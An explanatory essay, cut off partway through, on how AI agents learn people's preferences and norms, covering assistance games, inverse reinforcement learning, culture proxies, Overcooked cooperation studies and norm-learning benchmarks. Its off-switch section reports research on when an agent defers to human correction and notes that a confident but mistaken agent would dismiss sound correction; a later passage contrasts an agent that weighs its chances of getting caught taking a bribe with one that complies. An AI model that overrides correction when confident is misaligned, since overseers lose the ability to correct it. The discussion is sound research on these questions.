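# How AI agents learn the preferences and norms of the people they work with, across cultures and contexts

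## What an agent has to learn about the people it works with

An AI agent is a system that takes actions over several steps to reach a goal, rather than only answering a question. Some agents book meetings or write software, others steer robots, and nearly all of them work among people who have never fully written down what they want or which rules they follow. Computer scientists, legal scholars and social scientists all study how an agent can learn these things. Gal and Grosz (2022), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, write that early agents treated other people as part of the environment, while later ones represent a person as someone with beliefs and plans about which the agent has only partial information. In one of their examples, a driver-assistance system has news of a traffic jam. Whether the news is useful depends on whether the driver plans to stop at a pharmacy on the way home, and the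 system has no record of that plan.

Suppose an assistant has to set up a weekly call between an office in Hamburg and one in São Paulo. The time difference, five hours in the European summer and four in winter, is part of the context, meaning the circumstances of the task that hold whatever anyone thinks of them. The project lead in São Paulo would rather talk before ten than after lunch. This is a preference, one person's ranking of outcomes or answers, which she may state or others may infer from her choices. Both offices write all times in Hamburg time, though São Paulo time would have worked just as well. This is a convention, a pattern people keep to because others do. Nobody in the Hamburg office accepts an invitation without an agenda. This is a norm, a group's shared classification of behaviour as acceptable or not, which members uphold by how they respond to violations. Any visible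 negative response, from a frown to a fine, is a sanction; here, the sender gets no answer.

The four are easiest to tell apart by what happens after a mistake. If the assistant gets the time difference wrong, half the people miss the call. If it picks a late slot, one person is less happy, and she can waive her preference. A time in the wrong format only confuses people. A missing agenda makes them resentful, and no single member of the office can waive the rule for the rest. An assistant that treats the lead's preference for mornings as an office norm will turn down afternoon slots for everybody, and one that treats the agenda norm as a colleague's preference will stop following it when that colleague leaves.

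A convention becomes a norm once people start to disapprove when others depart from it. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) points out that many norms, such as dress codes and greeting rituals, have arbitrary content, yet groups enforce them vigorously. Norms cover almost every act, including those a group permits. For example, letting people choose their own books is as much a norm as banning blasphemous ones.

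### Four kinds of evidence

The assistant can begin with observed behaviour, such as old calendars that show which calls the project lead accepted and which she declined. Inverse reinforcement learning uses such records to estimate a reward function, which assigns each situation a number for how good it is. It looks for the function that best explains what the person did. The method has to assume that people choose more or less well, and they often don't. The project lead may have declined a call because she was ill, or accepted one out of habit. More fundamentally, Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that an observer cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a person is pursuing a goal imperfectly or pursuing the opposite goal and failing at it, unless the observer adds assumptions about how people err. Behaviour is also a poor guide to norms. Even if everybody in the office has coffee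 at ten, they may not mind a colleague who doesn't.

Sanctions fill that gap. In *Community Perspective*, an interview published by Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 research programme, Gillian Hadfield, a professor of government and of computer science at Johns Hopkins University, describes how people on the bus to work see other passengers respond to rough language, or to someone who keeps a seat while a pregnant woman stands. Sanctions can be hard to interpret because they seldom come with an explanation. Wynn and colleagues list silence, avoidance and withdrawn cooperation among the usual forms. An invitation might go unanswered because it had no agenda, the time was bad or the recipient's inbox was full. In Wynn and colleagues' experiments, agents built on language models (programs trained on large amounts of text) copied a group's odd habits along with the one rule that the group enforced, and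 continued even when needless copying carried a penalty. The agents lacked normative competence, which is the ability to notice sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them, and adjust.

A third source is the stated comparison. People mark the better of two answers to the same request, and developers then train the model towards the kind of answers people chose. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known version of this method, shaped most of today's assistants. The method scales well, but the comparisons carry little information and become outdated. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) gives the case of two groups who disagree about online speech, one because open debate serves truth, the other because harmful speech injures people's dignity. People can argue over these positions and perhaps reconcile them, but a set of comparisons records only that the groups rank the options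 in opposite order. Developers also collect the comparisons at one time, so the model continues to reflect what *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) calls a static snapshot, while its users and their norms change.

Written rules are the most explicit of the four. Examples include an office handbook and the list of principles Anthropic uses to train its models, in a method called Constitutional AI. Anyone can read, criticise and amend such a text, but applying it is harder than it looks. Hadfield and colleagues showed people pictures of clothing and asked some whether an outfit had short sleeves and others whether it broke a rule against short sleeves. The second group was less likely to say yes. Deciding that someone has broken a rule evidently involves more than checking a fact, so an agent with only the text of the rule will be stricter than the people who live under it.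 Hadfield criticises constitutions for AI on similar grounds, arguing that a national constitution works because courts and citizens keep deciding what it means, and that the text alone settles little.

### The assistance game

Suppose an agent watches someone make coffee every morning and correctly infers that she values coffee. If it simply took over her reward function, it would now be after coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this example to argue that an agent should aim at the person's reward, and learn as it goes what that reward is. Their model, now usually called an assistance game, has two players, a person and an agent. At each step the world is in some state s, the person takes an action a_H, the agent takes an action a_R, and both receive the same reward:

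R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

The letter θ (theta) stands for the aspects of the person's goal that determine how good an outcome is. Only the person knows θ. The agent starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises those probabilities after every action it observes. Both players try to maximize the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards usually counting slightly less.

This agent has a reason to learn about θ without being told to, because its score depends on θ and it cannot see θ directly. Watching the person helps when their choices would depend on θ, and asking a question is worthwhile when the answer could improve the agent's next action enough to outweigh the interruption.

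The person has a reason to teach the agent. In an example from the same paper, a person and an agent make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items in any mix, and the agent then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But an agent that assumes she is simply making the most valuable items she can will infer from two paperclips that she probably likes paperclips a good deal, and will make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, the agent makes 50 of each, worth 50. This lowers the value of her own items by 0.04 but raises the value of the agent's by 3.2. People who know that an agent is learning from them therefore have good reason to act differently than they would alone.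 Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that they don't, so it will misinterpret their behavior.

The same structure makes the agent willing to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the agent can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow it or stop it. Suppose the scheduling assistant is about to move the weekly call, and estimates a 60 per cent chance that this helps the team (worth 10) and a 40 per cent chance that it does harm (worth −10). Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6 if the person stops the move exactly when it would do harm, because her veto then prevents the harm without losing any of the benefit.

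The value of waiting depends on that proviso. If she answers wrongly with probability q, waiting is worth 6 − 10q, and once q passes 0.4 the agent does better to go ahead without her. If the agent is 99 per cent sure that the move is good, the threshold drops to an error rate of one per cent. The paper uses a finer model of human error, in which people slip less often when more is at stake, but there too the reason to defer weakens as the agent becomes more certain or the person more erratic. Sometimes the agent should not defer. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. The worrying case is an agent that is certain but mistaken, because it will dismiss a sound correction as human error.

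Correction can also fail because the agent reads people too literally. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study an agent that helps a person stack blocks into one of two shapes. At one point, the only good next move for the first shape is to put a block at the side, while for the second shape a block at the side and a block on top are equally good. The person wants the first shape and puts a block at the side. An agent that treats this as a plain demonstration raises its probability for the first shape from b to at most 2b/(1 + b). If it starts at 0.25, it reaches at most 0.4 and builds the wrong shape. When the starting probability is below one third, the person has no move that prevents this. An agent that assumes she chose her move partly to inform it can infer that she wants the first shape, because someone who wanted the second would have put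 the block on top, a good move only for that shape. The proof covers a restricted class of games, but it shows that being free to correct an agent helps little if the agent's model of people doesn't allow for hints.

Assistance games stayed small for years because finding the best strategy under this kind of uncertainty takes an enormous amount of computation. Earlier studies had around ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for the building game Minecraft, where the goal could be any of more than 10^400 houses and only the human player saw the blueprint. When players broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant removed others like them. Players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert. The team did not test an assistant trained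 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they thought would be hard to apply to single moves in a building game, so there is no direct comparison with the dominant method. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the assistance game to conversation, where the user's intent takes the place of the blueprint.

### Preferences or norms

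A blueprint is an unusually convenient goal because it is complete, it doesn't change during the task, and one person holds it. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that human preferences are not like this.

Preferences can be incomplete. Someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom may rank neither option above the other without holding them equal. An agent then has no ranking to discover, however well it asks, and a θ that gives every outcome a single number imposes a ranking or a tie where she has neither. Preferences also change. In the assistance game θ is static by definition, but people learn, reflect, take up new ways of life, and adjust their wishes to what they can get, sometimes under oppressive conditions. An agent that serves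 a person for years will influence what she comes to want, and aiming to serve her current preferences doesn't settle which of those influences are legitimate.

With more than one person there is the further matter of adding up. The usual argument for doing so is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person's choices fit a utility function, a number for each outcome with higher numbers for better ones. Suppose that the system's choices fit one too, that everyone holds the same beliefs about what will happen, and that the system always sides with a unanimous group. Then the system's utility has to be a weighted sum of theirs:

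U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem does not supply the weights. Choosing them means deciding how much one person's gain counts against another's loss, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that there is a common scale for comparing the two. In practice, developers pool the comparisons of many raters, which amounts to a vote under the Borda count, where an option gets a point for each option ranked below it on each ballot. If most raters overlook a demeaning stereotype, the trained model is likely to miss it too.

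They propose instead that an agent should follow norms that suit its role, negotiated by the people affected. A self-driving car, for example, follows the rules of the road. A good assistant does not presume to know what someone wants, leaves the hard choices to her, and refuses to harm others on her behalf. In scheduling the weekly call, the assistant would follow terms that both offices could accept, perhaps alternating the inconvenient hour between them, and serve individual wishes within those terms, rather than look for the slot with the least total annoyance. Preferences would still count as evidence. The paper argues that when raters judge which of two answers is less harmful, they are already applying a standard to a case, even if engineers describe it differently.

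An agent has to learn norms too, from the same calendars, silences, comparisons and handbooks, with all the gaps described above. Norms are harder to learn in one respect. The person in an assistance game knows her own θ, but no single member of an office is the authority on its norms, and a colleague who explains them may be wrong. Hadfield says in the interview with AI2050 that human values "are not ground truth, they are the equilibrium", meaning that they consist in how the members of a group keep responding to each other. An agent that joins the group therefore becomes part of the pattern it is trying to learn. For example, if scheduling assistants start accepting invitations without an agenda, the Hamburg rule may disappear within the year.

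The other reply is that norms can be unjust. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that many are oppressive, and rely on fair negotiation to remove those. Kazeev and Phan (2026) answer in *Position* that a negotiation among people with harmful values will endorse those values. Where bribery is a normal way to get things done, an agent that followed local norms would help its user manage the payments. Kazeev and Phan instead want agents to be competent within limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that no local custom can override. Within those limits, they would let language, manners and a wide range of value choices vary locally.

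A minimum standard of this kind deals with the bribe, but it is less clear who has the standing to set it. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) discusses an assistant that refuses to gender an email draft because its training forbids it. The user is then subject to a standard she never accepted and had no say in. How people arrive at a rule matters to those who have to follow it. In Hadfield's fieldwork among the Turkana of Kenya, whose elders settle disputes, respondents felt less obliged to help enforce an order to repay stolen goats if the elders had not announced their meeting in every village, as custom requires. An agent that learned only the elders' verdict would miss part of why people feel bound by it.

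For most daily work, the disagreement matters less than its tone suggests. The agenda rule, the choice of clock and the early slot don't come close to violating any plausible minimum standard, and in such matters both sides want the agent to learn how the people it works with do things.

### What studies mean by culture

Many of the norms an agent meets belong to groups larger than an office, and studies of these groups usually describe them in terms of culture. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) cites a 1952 survey that found 164 definitions of the word. Most definitions include values, beliefs, norms, traditions and artefacts that a population shares and that are fairly stable over time. Researchers can hardly measure all of these, so they sample a cultural group, typically the residents of a country or people who report a certain ethnicity, and use that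 group as a proxy for the culture.

In language technology, the most common stand-in for culture is language. Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026), in *CultureMINE*, surveyed more than 375 papers and found that people who build cultural datasets rely more on coarse stand-ins than on established social science frameworks. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) shows that people who share a language can differ in their beliefs about health, their clinical norms and the resources available to them. A medical question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Country is no more reliable as a stand-in. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) criticises one test of cultural knowledge for putting Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. These measures are still of some use, and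 *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) suggests treating them as partial evidence of how people live and communicate.

A person's country is only a partial guide to their values. Taras and colleagues pooled 558 studies that used the field's best-known type of questionnaire, which was started by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede and scores people on values such as individualism. They estimated that about 80 per cent of the variation in those values was between people within the same country, and only 20 per cent was between countries. Hofstede's own estimate was lower still, with country accounting for 4.2 per cent of the variation in survey answers.

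When 80 per cent of the variation in scores lies within countries, a country's average is a poor guide to any one resident. If one country averages a standard deviation above the mean of all countries and another a standard deviation below, a random resident of the lower-scoring country will still outscore a random resident of the higher-scoring one about one time in four, assuming scores follow a bell curve. An average can even describe nobody. If half an office wants to meet at eight in the morning and the other half at four in the afternoon, the average is noon. Treating a group's average as a fact about its members is called the ecological fallacy, and an agent commits it whenever it infers one person's manners from their nationality.

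Current models seem inclined to do that. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared the advice of three language models with and without a statement of the user's country, and found that stating the country made the advice much more collectivist. The baseline used only the United States, so the results don't fully separate the effect of stating a country from the effect of which country it was. A cleaner comparison held the country fixed and changed the language of the request. The shifts were smaller, and writing in the user's native language made Claude more collectivist but Gemini more individualist.

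According to Taras and colleagues, country is a fair proxy when people within it are alike and differ from people across the border. Institutions often meet that test, because laws, school systems and much of economic life stop at the border. Values meet it much less often, and Taras and colleagues suggest that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions or social classes. The assistant scheduling the weekly call can therefore rely on country for public holidays and clock changes, but the project lead's last ten replies are probably a better guide to whether she minds a call at six.

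## A kitchen game: inferring a group's generosity from its play

Overcooked is a video game in which players cook and serve meals together against the clock. It became a standard test of cooperation between people and agents after *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version for research. In this version, two chefs share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and serve the soup, and both earn the same points. Each chef therefore knows the other's goal, but has to work out which pot the other will fill first, which way they will walk round the counter and whether they will fetch the dish.

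By then, agents had beaten human experts at games such as Go and StarCraft after self-play, or practising against copies of themselves. Carroll and colleagues suspected that self-play would fail in cooperation, because a partner who does something unexpected loses both players points, while an opponent who plays worse than expected just makes a game easier to win. They trained some agents by self-play and others alongside a program that imitated recordings of human players. Sixty people then played five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The agents that had practised with the imitation scored higher in three kitchens and about as well as the best of the others in the remaining two. The self-play agents had developed rigid habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they moved as if everyone would walk in one direction, and kept bumping into the human player until that player gave way.

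Recordings of people are expensive, and researchers soon found that variety in training could replace them. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 agents separately so that each would develop its own habits. They saved a copy of each from the start, middle and end of its training to stand in for novices and experts, then trained a new agent to cooperate with the whole collection. In a study with 114 people, this agent outscored one that had learned from human recordings, and people preferred it. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) varied the kitchens instead. Their agent practised only with itself, but in layouts from a generator that can produce about 10^17 of them. In a study with 80 people, it scored below the best agent trained specifically in the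 test kitchens, but it bumped into people less and they rated it the better partner.

The newest methods train an agent with many partners in many kitchens. The agent that Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained this way in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) scored highest of six methods when paired with 73 human players. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that teams of a person and an agent generally scored lower than teams of two agents, and attributes this to the players' uneven experience. *OvercookedV2* (2025) calls the original game inadequate as a test of coordination with strangers, and offers kitchens in which a cook sees only the nearest squares.

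Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers on this kind of coordination in Overcooked. Most of them assume the goal is to make as many soups as possible. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player with a different goal. The player dislikes onions and starts a tomato soup, but an agent trained by Strouse and colleagues' method adds onions to it, which leaves both players with a worthless mixture. An agent therefore has to learn what its partner wants, even if it already has the full scoring rules.

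### Two kitchens and a bridge

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, redesigned the game so that players' moves would show how generous they are. Each chef has a separate kitchen and a separate score, with 10 points for every soup. In the left kitchen the onions are close to the stove, while the chef on the right has to walk much further for them. A single square of counter, the "cooperation bridge", joins the two kitchens. The chef on the left can leave an onion there for the other chef, but this takes time away from making their own soup.

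The researchers, most of them at the University of Washington, recruited 300 adults in the United States through three online platforms; 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. The researchers expected the Latino participants to share more, because earlier work describes Latinos in the United States as more collectivist, meaning more inclined to put a group's welfare before personal gain.

Everyone played three rounds of 60 seconds. In Round 1 the participant had the easy kitchen, and the chef on the right asked for help by putting an exclamation mark on the bridge whenever it passed by empty-handed. In Round 2 the participant moved to the hard kitchen. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had a neighbour who left onions on the bridge, and the other half had one who never did. In Round 3 everyone returned to the easy kitchen. The other chef was a bot in every round, which the researchers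 did not disclose.

In Round 1, Latino participants gave away an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, or about one onion for every four soups. White participants gave away 0.14, or about one for every seven. The difference was statistically significant only in this round.

The gap between the groups may not be purely cultural. The researchers paid everyone about two dollars regardless of score, so generous players gave up only points, and they acknowledge that playing for real money might have changed the difference between the groups. Men also shared more than women in Round 1, and the paper's supplement reports that this effect was twice as large as the ethnic one. Men made up 48 per cent of the Latino participants but only 22 per cent of the White ones. The researchers confirmed that the Latino group was still significantly more generous, but they sorted the recordings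 for training their agents by ethnicity alone. Each agent's training data therefore reflected its group's mix of men and women as well as any cultural differences.

### From play to a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds, by trial and error, the behaviour that maximises the reward. Oliveira and colleagues used recordings from Round 1 only, and cut them into short stretches that begin when a participant picks up an onion and end when the participant puts it down. Of the 2,958 stretches, 476 (16 per cent) ended at the bridge (sharing) and the rest at the participant's own pot (cooking). They trained one agent on the stretches from Latino participants and another on those from White participants. For comparison, they trained a third only on stretches that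 ended in sharing and a fourth only on those that ended in cooking.

The learning program doesn't see a kitchen. It sees features, which here are 18 numbers that describe each moment of play. Some give the chef's position relative to the onions, the stove and the bridge, or the direction in which the chef is facing. Others answer yes or no, for example to whether there is an onion on the bridge or whether the other chef is holding one. In the simplest form of the method, the reward for a situation s is a weighted sum of its features:

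r(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + wₖfₖ(s)

Each f is a feature, and each w is a weight that expresses how much the feature is worth. The task is to find the weights, which takes a loop of four steps:

1. The program begins with arbitrary weights.
2. An agent practises until it collects as much of this provisional reward as it can.
3. The program compares how often each feature occurs in the agent's play and in the people's play.
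4. It adjusts every weight according to the difference, and returns to step 2.

The adjustment in step 4 is

new w = old w + α × (average of f in people's play − average of f in the agent's play)

where α is a small number that sets the pace of learning. Suppose that people leave an onion on the bridge in 16 per cent of stretches and the agent, with its current weights, in only 5 per cent. The difference is positive, so the weight on "onion on bridge" rises. In the next cycle the agent finds sharing more rewarding and does it more often. The loop ends when the agent's play resembles the people's. Oliveira and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a small neural network, which can also capture combinations of features, but the comparison that drives the learning is the same.

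To allow for imperfect play, the version in this study, called maximum entropy, assumes that the probability of a course of action τ grows with the exponential of its total reward:

P(τ) ∝ exp(r(s₁) + r(s₂) + … + r(sₙ))

Better routes are more likely, but every route is possible, so the calculation still works when a participant wanders into a corner. This is an assumption about how people err, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that every observer needs an assumption of this kind.

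Both groups' reward functions assigned a high value to onions in the player's own pot, which is the stated aim of the game. The function inferred from the Latino group's play assigned more value than the other group's did to an onion on the bridge and to the other chef holding an onion. Oliveira and colleagues consider it an advantage that a designer can read and check these values, which is much harder with a large language model.

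To express generosity as a single number, they define a sharing ratio. They take a recorded path that ends in sharing and one that ends in cooking, calculate the learned reward at every step, rescale it to lie between 0 and 1, and average it over the path:

sharing ratio = average reward along the sharing path / average reward along the cooking path

If the sharing path averaged 0.3 and the cooking path 0.6, for instance, the ratio would be 0.5. The agent trained only on sharing had the highest ratio, followed by the agent trained on Latino play, the one trained on White play and the one trained only on cooking. Even the cooking-only agent had a ratio above zero, because both paths include moments that earn reward, such as holding an onion. The ratio compares the rewards assigned to the two acts, not the number of onions an agent gives away.

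A reward function can also reproduce generous play without identifying the motive. A participant may pass an onion out of concern for the other chef, to make the exclamation mark go away, or because the bridge is close by. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study this problem mathematically. In their model of two players, the first player acts on

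R₁ = r₁ + λ₁r₂

where r₁ and r₂ are what each player wants personally and λ₁ is the weight the first gives to the second's welfare. It is 0 for an egoist, 1 for someone who cares equally about both, and negative for someone who is spiteful. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that watching every player in two groups is enough to separate λ from personal wants, provided that the groups behave differently enough and that everyone responds to the others in a consistent way. Play in a single group generally leaves the rewards ambiguous.

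They tested the idea with three simulated chefs, all selfish or mildly spiteful, who worked in pairs. The program estimated the chefs' altruism nearly ten times more accurately with data from all three pairings than with data from one. They then built artificial partners from the inferred rewards and increased λ to make them kinder. When an earlier method had inferred the rewards from one pairing, increasing λ did not help the other chef and sometimes harmed it. In Round 1 of the Washington study, every participant faced the same bot in the same position, so by this reasoning the recordings give little basis for separating concern for the other chef from the other motives.

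### New kitchens and a new task

Unlike a memorized sequence of moves, a learned reward function should still work when the surroundings change. Oliveira and colleagues tested their reward functions in six new layouts without further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three layouts, more in two, and about the same in one. The agent trained on Latino play had the higher sharing ratio in all six. Both agents had fairly high ratios where sharing took fewer steps, as it did in the original kitchen, so the ratio depended on effort as well as on the group whose play the agent had learned from.

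The second test replaced the kitchen game with "keep or donate", in which an agent decides at each of 100 steps whether to give one unit of money to a poorer neighbour. Both pay expenses of one or two units per step, averaging 1.2. The agent earns about 1.25 units per step on average, so it barely breaks even. The neighbour earns about 0.25, so without gifts it is nearly always broke.

The kitchen features don't apply here, so the researchers translated them by hand. "Onions in pot" became "I have the resource", and "other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource". They set the value of having money at 1 for both agents. The value of the neighbour having money was 0.27 for the agent trained on Latino play and 0.08 for the one trained on White play. They also added a penalty of 1 for running out.

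A donated unit keeps the neighbour solvent for about one step, which is worth 0.27 to the first agent and 0.08 to the second. If the donor later runs out because of the gift, it loses the reward of 1 for holding money and incurs the penalty of 1. By a rough calculation, giving is therefore worthwhile when the chance of running out this way is below about one in seven for the first agent and one in 25 for the second. In the simulation, the first agent did donate more often, and both tended to give when their own balance was high and the neighbour's was exhausted.

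That result was close to inevitable once the researchers had carried 0.27 and 0.08 over from the kitchen game to the donation game. They acknowledge that they did the hard part of the generalization themselves, which was seeing that onions and money are both resources. No people played the donation game, so nobody knows whether the Latino participants would have given more money than the White ones. The paper cites a reason for doubt. Maasai men in East Africa play a standard trust game differently when the experimenter describes it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If describing a game differently can change how generous people are, switching from onions to money may do so too.

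### The average and the individual

One objection to such an agent is that it would stereotype people. The Washington figures help gauge how serious this would be. The standard deviation of sharing in Round 1 was 0.28 among Latino participants and 0.21 among White participants, so the gap of 0.10 onions per soup is about 0.4 standard deviations. If sharing followed a bell curve in both groups, a guess that a random Latino participant shared more than a random White participant would be right about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. The bell curve is a rough fit, since nobody can share fewer than zero onions and many participants must have shared few or none.

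The same figures imply that group membership accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in sharing, close to Hofstede's estimate for countries. Guessing a participant's generosity from their group's average, rather than the average of all 300, would reduce the typical error by only about 2 per cent. The objection is therefore right about individuals. An agent that relied on ethnicity would be wrong nearly as often as one that ignored it, and would also be unfair.

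Oliveira and colleagues compare the agent to a child, who picks up a community's values by living in it, without a list of rules and without classifying anyone. In the University of Washington's announcement of the study, the psychologist and co-author Andrew Meltzoff calls such values more "caught" than "taught". The researchers see the alternative as a single set of values for everybody, drawn from text across the internet, which would fit some communities badly. An agent that learns from the people around it could also follow them as their values change.

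Pooling data across people also has a practical advantage. The average participant supplied about ten stretches of play, of which one or two ended at the bridge. That is too little data to fit a reward function with 18 inputs. The agent can instead start from what it learned from the group and correct that as it observes a particular person.

How well this answers the objection depends on whether the agent keeps learning after the start. An agent that watches a workplace and keeps adjusting to the people in it doesn't need ethnic labels, which served only to create two groups for the experiment. But Rajesh Rao, the study's senior author, also suggests in the announcement that a company could tune a model to a culture's values before releasing it there. Users would then start with an agent tuned to their culture's average, and would depend on it to notice that they differ from that average.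 The agents in the study could not do this, because their reward functions were fixed after training.

Oliveira and colleagues warn that an agent learning from a group could absorb its prejudice as easily as its generosity, and suggest filters on what the agent learns and does. They also raise the possibility of fraud, since an agent that can imitate a person's culture could use the resemblance to win that person's trust.

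### How a helpful bot changed the players

Participants whom the bot had helped in Round 2 gave away about twice as many onions per soup in Round 3 as they had in Round 1. Those with the selfish bot shared about as much as before. Participants were assigned a bot at random, so the help probably caused the increase. It came after one minute with the helpful bot. By comparison, the averages of the two ethnic groups differed by a factor of 1.7. The experiment ended a minute later, so it is unknown whether the effect lasts.

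Other research with the game also finds that people adjust to their AI partners. Carroll and colleagues noticed that players learned the self-play agents' fixed routes and moved out of their way in time. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people who worked with an agent tended to take over the serving and leave the onions to the agent, although the team's score did not change.

Most training methods don't account for this because they use partners that never learn. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a version of the game where two cooks have to settle on one of three recipes without talking. Agents from earlier methods succeeded about 95 per cent of the time with partners who stuck to one recipe, but between 35 and 56 per cent with partners who adapted. The researchers therefore trained their own agent with adaptive partners. With 25 human players,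 it completed 80 per cent of the dishes, compared with 52 per cent for the strongest earlier method. In simulation, it succeeded largely by choosing a recipe first, which it usually did. Its partner followed in 84 per cent of those games, so the agent's choice usually prevailed.

An agent that learns values from the people around it will influence the behavior it learns from in a similar way. Oliveira and colleagues trained their agent on Round 1, before any bot had helped anyone. If they had used Round 3 and the participants who had received help, the method would probably have inferred a more generous reward function from the same people, and a bot's help would have caused part of that generosity.

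## NormGym: learning a community's unwritten rules

Players in the kitchen game had no way to reprimand a selfish chef, so the agents trained on recordings of it learned how often people shared onions but could not learn whether those people considered sharing a duty. An agent that joins a community has to distinguish what people usually do from what they think they ought to do.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the ability to learn a community's unwritten rules. It gives the example of a new care home employee, who has to work out where to walk without disturbing residents, when anyone may change the television channel and how people line up for snacks. A new employee usually picks up these rules fairly quickly from how others behave and from the occasional reprimand, and a care robot would have to do the same.

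### Competence and compliance

In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell mathematically define normative competence, the ability to learn from sanctions. An agent is competent if it can enter a community without knowing its rules and do almost as well, sanctions included, as an agent that knew them from the start. It must do so across the whole range of communities considered, which differ in which acts they accept and how they sanction the rest. The gap between the two agents can rarely be zero, because even the best newcomer must incur one sanction if it can discover a rule only by breaking it.

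The essay distinguishes competence from compliance, which means following the rules even when nobody would punish a violation. Suppose an agent chooses suppliers for a large retailer, and a supplier with a record of late deliveries offers to send money to the agent's own crypto wallet. An agent that was only competent would estimate the chance of getting caught, while a compliant one would refuse the offer.

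Other cases are unclear even to a willing agent. A local politician might urge the retailer to drop a supplier who opposed his re-election. Another supplier might have won a small-claims judgment against the retailer and want its money before delivering anything more. People ask a lawyer or a colleague in such cases, and the essay proposes Model Specification Institutions as a similar source of advice for agents. A citizens' assembly, expert panel or jury would write down what is acceptable and keep the document up to date. It would also publish worked examples for training and run a service that agents could query while they work. The service would pass hard questions to a human jury or predict what such a jury would decide, and its predictions would be checked regularly against real verdicts. Members would be chosen through democratic procedures, not by AI developers. A trade association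 could set up an institution for its retailers, and a state could run one that confirms whether a court order is valid.

The essay also argues that agents should help enforce norms, for instance by refusing to deal with firms that ignore the law. Otherwise, as agents replace human business partners, people would have less reason to follow the rules.

Such institutions suit trade and law, where somebody has the authority and money to set them up. A care home is unlikely to have such an institution to decide who may change the TV channel, so an agent there would still have to learn the norms from the people around it.

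### Why groups enforce pointless rules

Testing whether a language model can learn a norm is hard, because the model has probably read about most of the norms people have. Li and colleagues therefore invented arbitrary ones. Real communities have arbitrary norms too. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) distinguish important rules, such as speed limits, which directly benefit someone when others follow them, from "silly rules", such as dress codes, which don't. People may still feel strongly about silly rules.

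The main example comes from ethnographic research on the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, and they smoke every part of the arrow over a fire, including the feathers. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine trips and used only nine, because they shot most of their game with a shotgun. An agent that learned arrow-making by inverse reinforcement learning might keep the steps that make an arrow fly and drop the rest. One Awá man makes his arrows differently, very long and with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the village.

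Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think that silly rules benefit groups because members can learn from them whether people still enforce rules at all. In their model, each member of a group regularly faces situations in which an outsider may break a rule and a bystander may be someone who punishes violations. If the rule is important, the member gains 1 when the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. If the rule is silly, she neither gains nor loses, but still learns whether the bystander is a punisher. She estimates the share of punishers from what she has seen, and can leave the group for a payoff of 0.

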